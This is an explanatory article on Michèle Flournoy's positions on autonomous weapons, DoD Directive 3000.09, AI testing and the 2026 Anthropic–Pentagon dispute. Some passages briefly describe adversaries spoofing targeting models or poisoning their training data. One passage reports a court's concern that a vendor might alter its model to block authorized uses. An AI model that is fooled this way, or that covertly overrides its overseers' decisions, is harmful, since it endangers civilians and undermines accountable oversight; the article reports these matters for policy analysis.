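# Michèle Flournoy on human judgment, autonomous weapons and responsible military AI

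## Who is Michèle Flournoy, and what does the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons require?

Michèle Flournoy (born 1960) is an American defense policy adviser who ran the policy office of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) from February 2009 to February 2012. She is a prominent advocate of bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the armed forces quickly, under binding safeguards. She makes this case most fully in "AI Is Already at War", an October 2023 essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs. Her limits on weapons are based on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

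The directive sets a design standard, requires testing, and requires two rounds of approval by senior officials for some weapons. It does not ban any class of weapon or require a person to approve each shot, so it is less strict than readers might think.

### Career and commercial ties

Flournoy first served in the Pentagon under President Clinton and was the principal author of the 1997 Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic statement of military strategy and force size. In 2007 she and Kurt Campbell founded the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. President Obama then appointed her under secretary of defense for policy, the highest post a woman had held in the department until then. Her best-known work there was on the war in Afghanistan and the 2011 intervention in Libya.

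After leaving government, she went into consulting. In 2017 she co-founded WestExec Advisors with Antony Blinken, later secretary of state, and became its managing partner. In 2018 she joined the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, which paid her about $440,000 over the first two years, mostly in stock options. She also advised Pine Island Capital, a private equity firm that raised $218 million in 2020 for military, aerospace and other investments. In the 2023 essay she disclosed advisory roles at Shield AI, which makes software that flies military aircraft without a pilot, and at Rhombus Power, which sells AI analysis to defense customers. In late 2020 she was a leading candidate for secretary of defense, but President-elect Biden chose Lloyd Austin.

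These ties have drawn criticism. Writers affiliated with the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to her directorship at Booz Allen. The group also attacked her November 2020 proposal for a new funding authority covering both the development and the testing of digital technologies, which it thought used "opaque" language to skirt oversight. Her financial interest is clear, because Shield AI sells the sort of product she wants the Pentagon to adopt faster. That is a reason to give less weight to her unsupported assurances, but it matters less for claims that readers can check against a public document such as the directive.

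### Who picks the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version of the rule that took effect on 25 January 2023, covers armed systems, lethal or not. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed drones, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It sorts the remaining weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target.

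A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software can still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and home in on the selected target, so a fire-and-forget missile normally counts as semi-autonomous. If the software selects the target, the weapon is autonomous, even if the rest of it is simple.

How the rule applies therefore depends heavily on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. A soldier who orders a strike on the column now moving up a certain road has selected a group. If the soldier instead orders a strike on any tank of a given model in the valley, the weapon selects the targets.

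Some autonomous weapons are also "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. They still count as autonomous because they need no further input to fire. Academic writers tend to use the terms "human in the loop", where a person must approve each engagement, and "human on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, matches the first roughly to the semi-autonomous category and the second to the operator-supervised one. The directive does not require a human in the loop, since it lays out a path to approval for weapons that work without one. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text to reporters, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system."

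### The human-judgment standard and the duty to test

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and critics dispute whether such a flexible standard constrains anyone. Reviewers must consider human judgment across the planning and employment of the weapon, which suggests that a commander may exercise it when deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what, and then have no part in the final second before it strikes. Those who authorize or operate the weapon must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

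Testing is supposed to show that such advance judgment will hold. The Department of Defense requires checks that the hardware and software meet their specifications and suit their purpose (verification and validation), followed by realistic trials against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior. If the system contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new data. Changes made after the first operational tests require new testing to make sure that critical safety features still work.

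The tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated and finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain more input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimize failures and their consequences. The glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not as getting the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Controls have to be understandable to a trained operator, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

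### Senior review, exemptions and waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, when a program moves from maturing its technology to building the weapon, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy (Flournoy's old post) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Requests go to the policy under secretary's office, and because all three officials must approve, the policy under secretary can block any request.

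At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, respects limits of time and place, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, they should have evidence that operators have trained on the actual controls and that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly, along with test results from realistic conditions, a monitoring regime and a completed legal review.

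Four kinds of weapon skip these reviews and go through ordinary procurement, though the testing duty still applies to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
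- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again against materiel only;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirements. The waiver covers only those requirements. The directive separately requires testing and requires each military service to obtain a legal review, so a weapon with a waiver could lawfully skip the panel's review but not these other steps. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, records an enacted provision on notification of waivers under the directive.

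Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review process is in practice. In October 2023, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it. Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it notes that the Pentagon has not said so directly. That inference goes a little too far, because the directive permits such weapons once the officials have signed, and its text doesn't show whether they have.

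### A loitering munition goes through the procedure

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until there is a target to strike. The Israeli Harpy has been able to detect and attack radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Suppose the US Army wants a munition that finds and attacks armored vehicles. A soldier launches it with a map boundary, a time limit and a library of vehicle types. The software searches the area, picks a vehicle and dives the munition at it.

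The weapon is armed and guided, so the directive applies. The soldier has chosen a type of target and a place, but not a specific target group, so the weapon is autonomous. None of the exemptions fits, because the munition attacks with lethal force and is not used for defense. The weapon would still need review if the Army had built it by adding software to an older munition that a pilot used to steer, because a modification that makes a weapon autonomous needs review like a new design.

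The Army therefore submits the project before formal development. The officials would ask, among other things, what happens if a school bus drives into the search area, and what the munition does if its time runs out before it finds a tank. If they approve, the Army builds and tests the munition, then submits the results for the second review. A refusal at either stage ends the project. If the Army later wanted to use the same munition to attack trucks in a city, the new targets and surroundings could differ enough from what the officials approved to require both reviews again.

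Small design changes can alter the munition's category and whether it needs senior review, even if the airframe and recognition software stay the same. Adding a video link and an abort button makes it operator-supervised, but it still needs senior review because it is used to attack, and the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. If the soldier must confirm each vehicle before the munition dives, it becomes semi-autonomous and doesn't need senior review.

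Just Security reports that Altius drones, made by the defense company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission alone. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. Settings and orders keep such a drone in the lighter category. The directive forbids combatant commanders (the officers who run US operations in each region or field) from using or modifying a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but this rule depends on people obeying it under pressure.

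The definitions are also unclear when a group of targets breaks up. A hypothetical in Just Security involves a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected the formation as a group, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one.

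### From 2012 to 2023

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is dated 21 November 2012 and signed by Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense. Flournoy had left nine months earlier. Nothing in the text indicates that she contributed to it. She is connected to the procedure because her former office helps run it.

Carter's text already contained the human-judgment standard, the testing duty and the double review. When Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued it in January 2023, the Pentagon's news service described the core as unchanged. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, attributed the update to advances in technology and to changes in the department's structure and the security environment. Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, but found no major new limits on development.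 The additions included a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review, and a working group to advise the services and support the reviewers.

Several provisions did change, and not all in the direction of caution.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics, with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at both stages | Under secretary for policy and vice chairman at both stages, plus one other under secretary at each |
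| Defensive exemption | Supervised weapons protecting crewed bases and platforms, with no humans as targets | Materiel targets only; now also covers networked defense and the protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets if the link fails | No separate rule |
| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review |
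| AI | No specific provisions | Ethical principles, tests of AI robustness, rapid reprogramming |

The losses on communications and legal review are smaller than they look. A drone designed to choose new targets when its link fails would still need senior approval, because it would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The services still have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews. A change in wording may matter more over time. In 2012 the rule required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, but since 2023 those measures have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do. The new wording reflects more accurately what testing can establish, and it gives officials more room to decide when they have enough confidence.

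The AI provisions import five ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted on 21 February 2020. The Pentagon calls these principles, together with the policies that carry them out, "responsible AI". They are:

1. Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they develop and use AI.
2. Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
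3. Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
4. Reliable: each capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
5. Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and engineers design it to detect and avoid unintended consequences.

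### The directive in 2026

The Trump administration, which calls the Pentagon the Department of War, has put this framework under pressure. A Pentagon memo of 9 January 2026 ordered a new policy for AI suppliers. Vendors would have to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and this demand soon led to a contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Association also reports that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints, which falls short of repealing them. Five months after the memo, the White House was still treating Directive 3000.09 as a policy in force that needed an update. Human Rights Watch's reading, that the memo dropped the requirement of human judgment, therefore goes further than later events support.

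That instruction came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It gave the secretary 90 days to issue a revised directive and required annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it keeps commanders accountable. It does not mention appropriate levels of human judgment, either to keep the standard or to remove it. The nearest equivalent is "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An abort button alone could meet that requirement, even if no one had thought carefully about where to send the weapon.

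The short deadline worried Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran. In a letter of 12 June, which DefenseScoop obtained (*Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether anyone had analyzed how the changes might endanger American troops. Gallego argued that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident. He added that an adversary who knew this might try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked for answers by 26 June.

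The update was still pending in late July. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear how the review ended, because no revised text or confirmation of a missed deadline had become public by early December.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would write the human-judgment standard and the existing review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer remove them by reissuing a directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, include fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. But the draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check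 that the weapons work in realistic conditions, though the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

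## What limits does Flournoy place on autonomous weapons?

In *AI Is Already at War*, Flournoy (2023) endorses limits the Pentagon had already adopted and proposes several more. These limits cover how commanders use AI-enabled weapons, what the weapons must be able to do, and what the companies that make them must disclose. None requires a person to approve each strike, and she does not say in the essay whether she would accept a weapon that selects and engages targets without human approval.

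### Rules she reports and rules she adds

Flournoy did not write the Pentagon's framework, but she calls it "a sound basis on which to build", so it is fair to count its rules among the limits she supports.

| Limit in the essay | Applies to | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Careful judgment by commanders and operators | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Pentagon rule |
| Use only within the parameters of the model's training and the rules of engagement | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Pentagon rule |
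| Compliance with the law of war, including the ability to tell combatants from civilians | AI-enabled weapons | Pentagon rule, as she words it |
| Clearly defined uses, and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves | All military AI | Pentagon principles of 2020 |
| No AI in nuclear command and control | Nuclear forces | Pentagon rule, as she reports it |
| Full disclosure of where training data came from | Vendors | Her addition |
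| Explainable behavior | Every model the department adopts | Her addition, extending a Pentagon principle |
| Openness about what the military will and will not use AI for | The department | Her addition |
| Strict data protection and cybersecurity | Vendors | Her addition |

The rule about training parameters is the most concrete of these. If engineers trained a munition to recognize tanks in open desert, a commander who uses it in a city breaks the rule, even if every tank there is a lawful target. Commanders can't follow the rule without knowing what the training covered, which is one reason to make vendors disclose their data.

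Flournoy's wording on civilians sets a stricter requirement for the weapon than the directive does. The law of war requires the people who plan and order an attack to distinguish between civilians and military targets. They may lawfully fire an artillery shell at a military target even though the shell cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. Flournoy writes that the weapon itself must be able to make the distinction. Taken literally, this could rule out a munition like the Harpy, which homes in on radar signals and cannot detect who is near the radar. But she presents the requirement as an example of existing rules, so she may have meant it only as shorthand for the legal duty.

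Her own proposals vary in force. She says the Pentagon "must" be open about its uses of AI and "should require" disclosure of training data, but she asks it only to "consider" making vendors put guardrails on how they develop AI. She doesn't give a list of uses she would rule out. Her demand for openness still challenged the department, because in the month her essay appeared its officials were declining to discuss which weapons had gone through senior review.

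### The failures behind the limits

Flournoy's first worry is that a model will mistake a person or an object for a target. Recognition software typically scores how closely a sensor image matches learned patterns, and a weapon built on it would attack when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to more mistaken attacks on buses and tractors, and raising it causes the weapon to miss more tanks. Better training reduces both errors, but no threshold eliminates both.

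Opaque models make these errors harder to predict. If every tank in the training images stood on sand, the model may have learned to recognize the tank, the sand, or some mixture of the two. Engineers who cannot see how it reaches its answers may not find out which from trials in the desert, and the weapon could then misidentify targets when the Army moves it to a town. Flournoy thinks the danger of opaque models is greatest when a military applies AI built for one setting to another "without enough testing and oversight".

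She also worries that opaque models could lead military planners to make dangerous decisions. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, has a similar concern. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he sees more risk in generals who trust their dashboards too much than in killer drones. The directive governs weapons, so it may not cover a planning tool that recommends targets to a general. Flournoy demands explainable behavior from any model the department adopts, which would include such a tool.

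An adversary can also cause failures on purpose. In Flournoy's example, the enemy spoofs a computer vision tool so that it targets a civilian vehicle instead of a military one. American forces then kill civilians, and the United States loses credibility and moral authority. The enemy could do this in the field, for instance by altering how the vehicle looks to a sensor, or earlier, by slipping false examples into the training data. Knowing where the data came from helps against false examples but does little against deception in the field, because a model trained on clean data can still be fooled. Corrupted data might also degrade a weapon or shut it down.

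An off switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that supervision by a human on the loop breaks down under realistic conditions. People tend to defer to automated systems, they have very little time to decide, and the machines work faster than they can think, so supervision turns into "rubber-stamping". Deference and time pressure would also affect a soldier who has to confirm every target, so requiring approval for each shot, though stricter than any limit on Flournoy's list, wouldn't guarantee that anyone had exercised judgment.

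### Would she accept a weapon that fires without approval?

Flournoy came closest to discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Washington Post Live's *Digital Transformation of the Military*, a joint interview in late 2021 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. She said that some military applications of AI "will not be consistent with American values", or with American interests, and that "we've got to sort through those", but she did not name any. Schmidt, who had co-chaired the National Security Commission on AI, said that its members wanted AI weapons to be "human guided". Flournoy had praised the commission's report a few minutes earlier, but the report is long, so her praise is weak evidence of her view on this one point in it.

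She also thought that "robot-on-robot" warfare was still "many, many years away", and described the applications then gaining ground as benign and very far from lethal uses. The gap between military AI and lethal uses soon narrowed. Duffy reports in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026 with the help of tools made by the AI company Anthropic. This doesn't refute her forecast, which was about robots fighting each other. Her warning in the same interview that the biggest risk was policy failing to keep up with the technology has held up better.

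The published notes for her podcast interviews don't say what limits she would place on autonomous weapons. Those for Fault Lines' *Breaking Barriers* (2023) list the future of autonomous weapons as a topic, and those for Foreign Affairs' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Transform the Military?* (2023) mention "killer robots" in passing, but neither gives her view. The notes for *A Conversation with Michele Flournoy*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group she advises, list AI and the future of warfare as a topic but do not mention autonomous weapons. In August 2026 she discussed AI and national security with students at Dartmouth College, but the Dickey Center's *Flournoy & Gould Join War & Peace Fellows* (2026) includes no remarks about autonomous weapons.

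The essay contains hints both that Flournoy would accept fully autonomous weapons and that she would limit them. She endorses a framework under which officials can approve autonomous weapons, and she writes hopefully about swarms under a single operator and about Replicator, a Pentagon program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones. One person could hardly approve every shot by a large swarm in a fast battle. But that person could still select a group of targets for the swarm, which would make the drones semi-autonomous, and "autonomous" in a program's description may refer only to how a drone flies. Flournoy also implies that ethical constraints bind the United States in its use of "fully autonomous weapons systems", and she welcomes a 2021 agreement in which 193 countries accepted the principle of human oversight of all AI, though oversight can mean much less than approving each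 shot.

Judging by these passages, Flournoy seems to accept autonomous weapons on the condition that they undergo senior review and testing. This is an inference from the policy she endorses; she hasn't stated it as her position. Nothing here supports calling her an opponent of all autonomous weapons or an advocate of lethal ones.

### Nuclear command and explainable models

Flournoy overstates US policy when she writes that the Pentagon has "forbidden the use of AI in its nuclear command-and-control systems". The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, commits the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Software may still assist with those actions. For example, an AI system that sorted satellite images for a warning officer would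 be consistent with the review but would break the ban Flournoy describes.

In one such example from her essay, software from Rhombus Power, a company she advised, helps warn officials at US Strategic Command about the movement of nuclear-armed missiles. Strategic Command runs the country's nuclear forces, and such a warning could plausibly inform a president's decision. Whether the software counts as part of nuclear command and control depends on how broadly the term is defined, and many analysts include early warning. Either way, a reader who took her sentence at face value would think AI is further from nuclear decisions than it is.

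Her demand for explainable models also goes too far if taken literally. She defines "explainable" as "fully understood by its users and developers", but no developer fully understands a large neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, can identify some of the features that a model responds to and trace parts of its computation. As of late 2026, they cannot fully explain how a leading model reaches its answers. The neural networks in computer vision tools are often smaller, but they pose the same problem. Applied strictly, her definition would keep most modern AI out of the armed forces, including the image analysis that she praises elsewhere in the essay.

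She seems to want something looser, because she adds that the rule should not stifle innovation and proposes to meet it through stronger testing. But testing shows how a model behaves in the situations tested, not why it behaves that way. A standard that engineers could meet would require operators to know when the model is reliable and developers to be able to diagnose its failures. That is close to the "traceable" principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020, so her addition would change less in practice than her definition suggests.

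### Is the human-judgment standard too vague?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive never defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". If officials can decide for themselves what is appropriate, they can approve a weapon with almost no human involvement and still comply. The organization wants "meaningful human control" instead. Its objection also applies to Flournoy's phrase "careful judgment", which is no more precise.

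People who know the directive well have interpreted it in incompatible ways. In GZERO Media's *Ash Carter Explains How the U.S. Military Uses Autonomous Weapons*, Ashton Carter, who signed the original version, says that under the directive "there will not be weapons that are autonomous" and that a human will always take part in the decision. The first claim contradicts the directive, which sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved. The second might be true if choosing where to send a weapon counts as part of the decision. Annett, at the National Defense University, finds in *Losing the Loop* that the directive leaves open how far humans should stay involved as AI systems become more autonomous.

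The standard's defenders reply that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and its targets are missiles over open water. A drone hunting fighters in a town has more time and far more ways to kill the wrong people. A single rule would be too slow for the ship or too lax for the drone. The US government has made this argument in United Nations talks. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University take a related view in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. They want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is, instead of whether it is autonomous.

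This is a good reason to leave "appropriate" undefined in a directive that covers everything from ship defenses to drones. But people outside the Pentagon would still need a way to tell whether officials had applied the standard strictly. The reviewers could publish the level of judgment they required for each class of weapon without revealing how a particular weapon works. Flournoy's call for openness supports this kind of disclosure, and would address much of the objection if the department acted on it.

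### The Anthropic dispute

Flournoy's proposals for vendors assume that the Pentagon wants safeguards and may have to impose them on companies. In 2026, however, Anthropic tried to impose safeguards on the Pentagon's use of its model Claude. Claude had been the first leading AI model on the government's classified networks, as Vincent (2026) recounts in a DefenseScoop article on the company's court case. When the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

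The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering (Constantin, *Anthropic*, 2026). Michael told reporters, "We want guardrails," but he wanted them "tuned for military applications" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and formal notice followed on 4 March. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) calls the designation unprecedented for an American company. It bars the department and its contractors from using Claude in defense work. Anthropic sued in two courts.

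The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that private companies should not be able to "dictate the terms of war" (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Former officials on the other side replied that a company may configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, and that the Department of War may buy from someone else (Society for the Rule of Law, 2026, *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War*).

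The courts split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government, finding that it wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions the department considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation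 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so.

These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier. They don't settle who should decide what military AI may do. A person can think the Pentagon should decide that and still think it was wrong to blacklist Anthropic.

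The reason to listen to vendors is that they know how they trained their models. Flournoy's rule against using a model outside its training depends on that knowledge, so a company that warns that its model is unfit to select targets is giving the Pentagon information she wanted it to have. But vendor limits are a weak control, because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal shortly after Hegseth's declaration and claimed to have secured every safety term that Anthropic had sought. According to a Fudan University commentary citing Reuters, Google's agreement rules out autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human supervision but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. The directive also uses "appropriate" without defining it, so the Pentagon is left to interpret the term.

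The Pentagon can also withdraw limits that it sets for itself, so Flournoy's plan works only as long as the department wants to be bound. For that reason, some of Anthropic's defenders wanted neither the company nor the Pentagon to have the final say. FAI's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), a letter of 5 March signed by two former navy secretaries, a former CIA director and others, asked Congress to set the boundaries by statute. Flournoy did not sign it and has made no known statement on the dispute. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* made a similar request for the 2027 defense bill.

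In 2023, Flournoy praised lawmakers for building bipartisan agreement before they legislated, and warned that heavy regulation could drive AI innovators out of the country. A law on when the armed forces may let a weapon choose its own targets would mostly avoid that danger, because it would restrict the military and leave companies free to develop what they like.

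## Why does she expect testing to speed up the use of military AI?

Flournoy thinks the armed forces will adopt AI widely only if people trust it, and that the Pentagon can earn this trust through testing. Test results give operators, lawmakers and the public a reason to believe a system works, which lets the Pentagon field it and keep it in service. Without that trust, Flournoy writes, troops would be unlikely to trust the tool after its first serious failure on the battlefield, and lawmakers would be likely to "suspend or prohibit its use". She therefore thinks the Pentagon needs safeguards to adopt AI quickly, since a ban could delay a program for years if it had cut six months of testing.

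Her case for testing has held up better than her forecast of what happens without it. On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, in a campaign that relied heavily on AI to process targets. The Pentagon later expanded its use of the software, and Congress did not suspend it.

### What the 2020 report found wrong with Pentagon testing

Flournoy made the argument earlier in "Building Trust through Testing" (October 2020). The report's thesis, as summarized by CSET, the Georgetown University center that hosted the launch, is that robust testing increases trust in AI systems and so speeds up their deployment. She wrote it with Avril Haines, who became director of national intelligence the following January, and Gabrielle Chefitz, an associate at Flournoy's firm WestExec. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, recommended a $540,000 contract with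 WestExec to produce and distribute the report.

The Pentagon developed its testing methods mainly for hardware. Officials write a fixed list of requirements for a missile, engineers build the missile, and testers check it against the list. Once it passes, the design changes little, so the result stays valid for years. Testers can also infer how a missile will perform in conditions they haven't tested, because one that works at 10°C and at 30°C will almost certainly work at 20°C.

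Neither shortcut is safe with machine learning. A model may recognize a tank at noon and miss it at dusk. Engineers also keep retraining the model, so last year's test results may not apply to the version now in use.

According to CSET, Flournoy said at the launch that the department's established testing system was poorly suited to AI. The report names three difficulties. Models are brittle, meaning they can fail abruptly in conditions unlike those they were trained on. Data is hard to get because testers need many labeled examples that the model has not seen. Systems are complex, so a model can pass its own tests and still fail when combined with a sensor, a database and a hurried operator.

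ITEA (2020), a professional association for testers, counted 11 recommendations. The main ones were:

- A coordinating body for AI testing in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, a reprinted FedScoop article, describes a team that would draw staff from across the services and report to the deputy secretary's office. It would mostly research testing methods, but would also assess particular models.
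- A framework that matches the testing to the risk. A model that predicts when a truck needs new brakes could then face lighter tests than one that picks targets.
- Research on priority problems in testing, together with industry and universities.
- New budget authority from Congress, so that the Pentagon could buy testing tools and studies from private companies more flexibly.

Flournoy also called for investment in red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, because adversaries "will try to poison the data". Chefitz wanted the Pentagon to borrow simulation methods and safety standards from industry, and to learn from self-driving car accidents.

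Flournoy and her co-authors knew that testing can delay the use of AI. Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that people in the department feared a "bottleneck", and Flournoy shared the concern. Her claim therefore depends on the Pentagon learning to test quickly. If it can't, everyone will see the delay but not the failures that testing prevented.

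### What testers must check after retraining

Suppose the Army fields the loitering munition from the earlier example, which searches an area for armored vehicles. The enemy then starts covering tanks with netting, and the munition misses most of them. Engineers collect new footage, retrain the recognition model and want to send out the update within days.

It isn't enough to confirm that the new model finds more tanks. In a made-up example, the old model flags 40% of netted tanks and mistakes 0.5% of tarp-covered farm trucks for tanks, while the new one flags 80% of the tanks and 2% of the trucks. On a test set with equal numbers of tanks and trucks, accuracy rises from about 70% to 89%. But in a valley with 10 tanks and 300 trucks, the old model would flag an average of 4 tanks and 1.5 trucks, and the new one 8 tanks and 6 trucks.

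Testers would first check that the images are labeled correctly and that no test image also appeared in the training data. They would rerun the old tests, since retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well, such as spotting tanks without netting. They would also have to recheck the score at which the munition attacks, because a score of 0.9 from the new model may not mean what it did before.

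Then the model goes back into the munition, where it might run too slowly for the guidance software. A red team would look for new ways to fool it, perhaps by draping netting over a bus. Operators would need to learn where the new version fails, because their habits come from using the old one.

The directive already requires new testing after changes like this, but doing it in days is difficult. With a library of test cases and a good simulator, engineers could run many of the checks overnight. Without them, every update could require another trip to the test range. Spending on testing could therefore speed up the military's use of AI even if it had no effect on trust.

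Testers will still miss some problems. CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a fact sheet from the Pentagon's chief AI office, concedes that complexity "makes testing all operating conditions impossible" and asks programs to keep monitoring systems after fielding. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human machine teaming* points out that there is also no agreed standard for how much testing is enough.

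### Staff, data and procurement

In the 2023 essay, Flournoy proposes ways to get the people and equipment for this work. She wants shared infrastructure that includes cloud services, common data standards, validated data sets and tools for testing models. A small program could then test its model without having to build its own infrastructure.

She also writes that few Pentagon staff understand AI well enough to test it or judge which models suit the military. To find more, she would create a digital corps modeled on the Army Medical Corps, a part-time digital reserve for tech workers, and a digital service academy whose graduates would have to work in government for at least five years. She would also loosen immigration rules. In the 2023 lottery for H-1B visas for skilled workers, the government selected fewer than 15% of eligible registrations.

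Her procurement proposals are more directly about speed. Officials would state the problem and the standards a solution must meet, then let companies compete, instead of spending years on detailed requirements. A tool's future users would give feedback while developers build and test it. Congress would let the department move money between AI projects more freely and provide bridge funding for successful pilot projects that don't yet have a regular budget. A new cadre of acquisition specialists, "the Green Berets of the acquisition force", would earn promotion by delivering and scaling commercial technology quickly.

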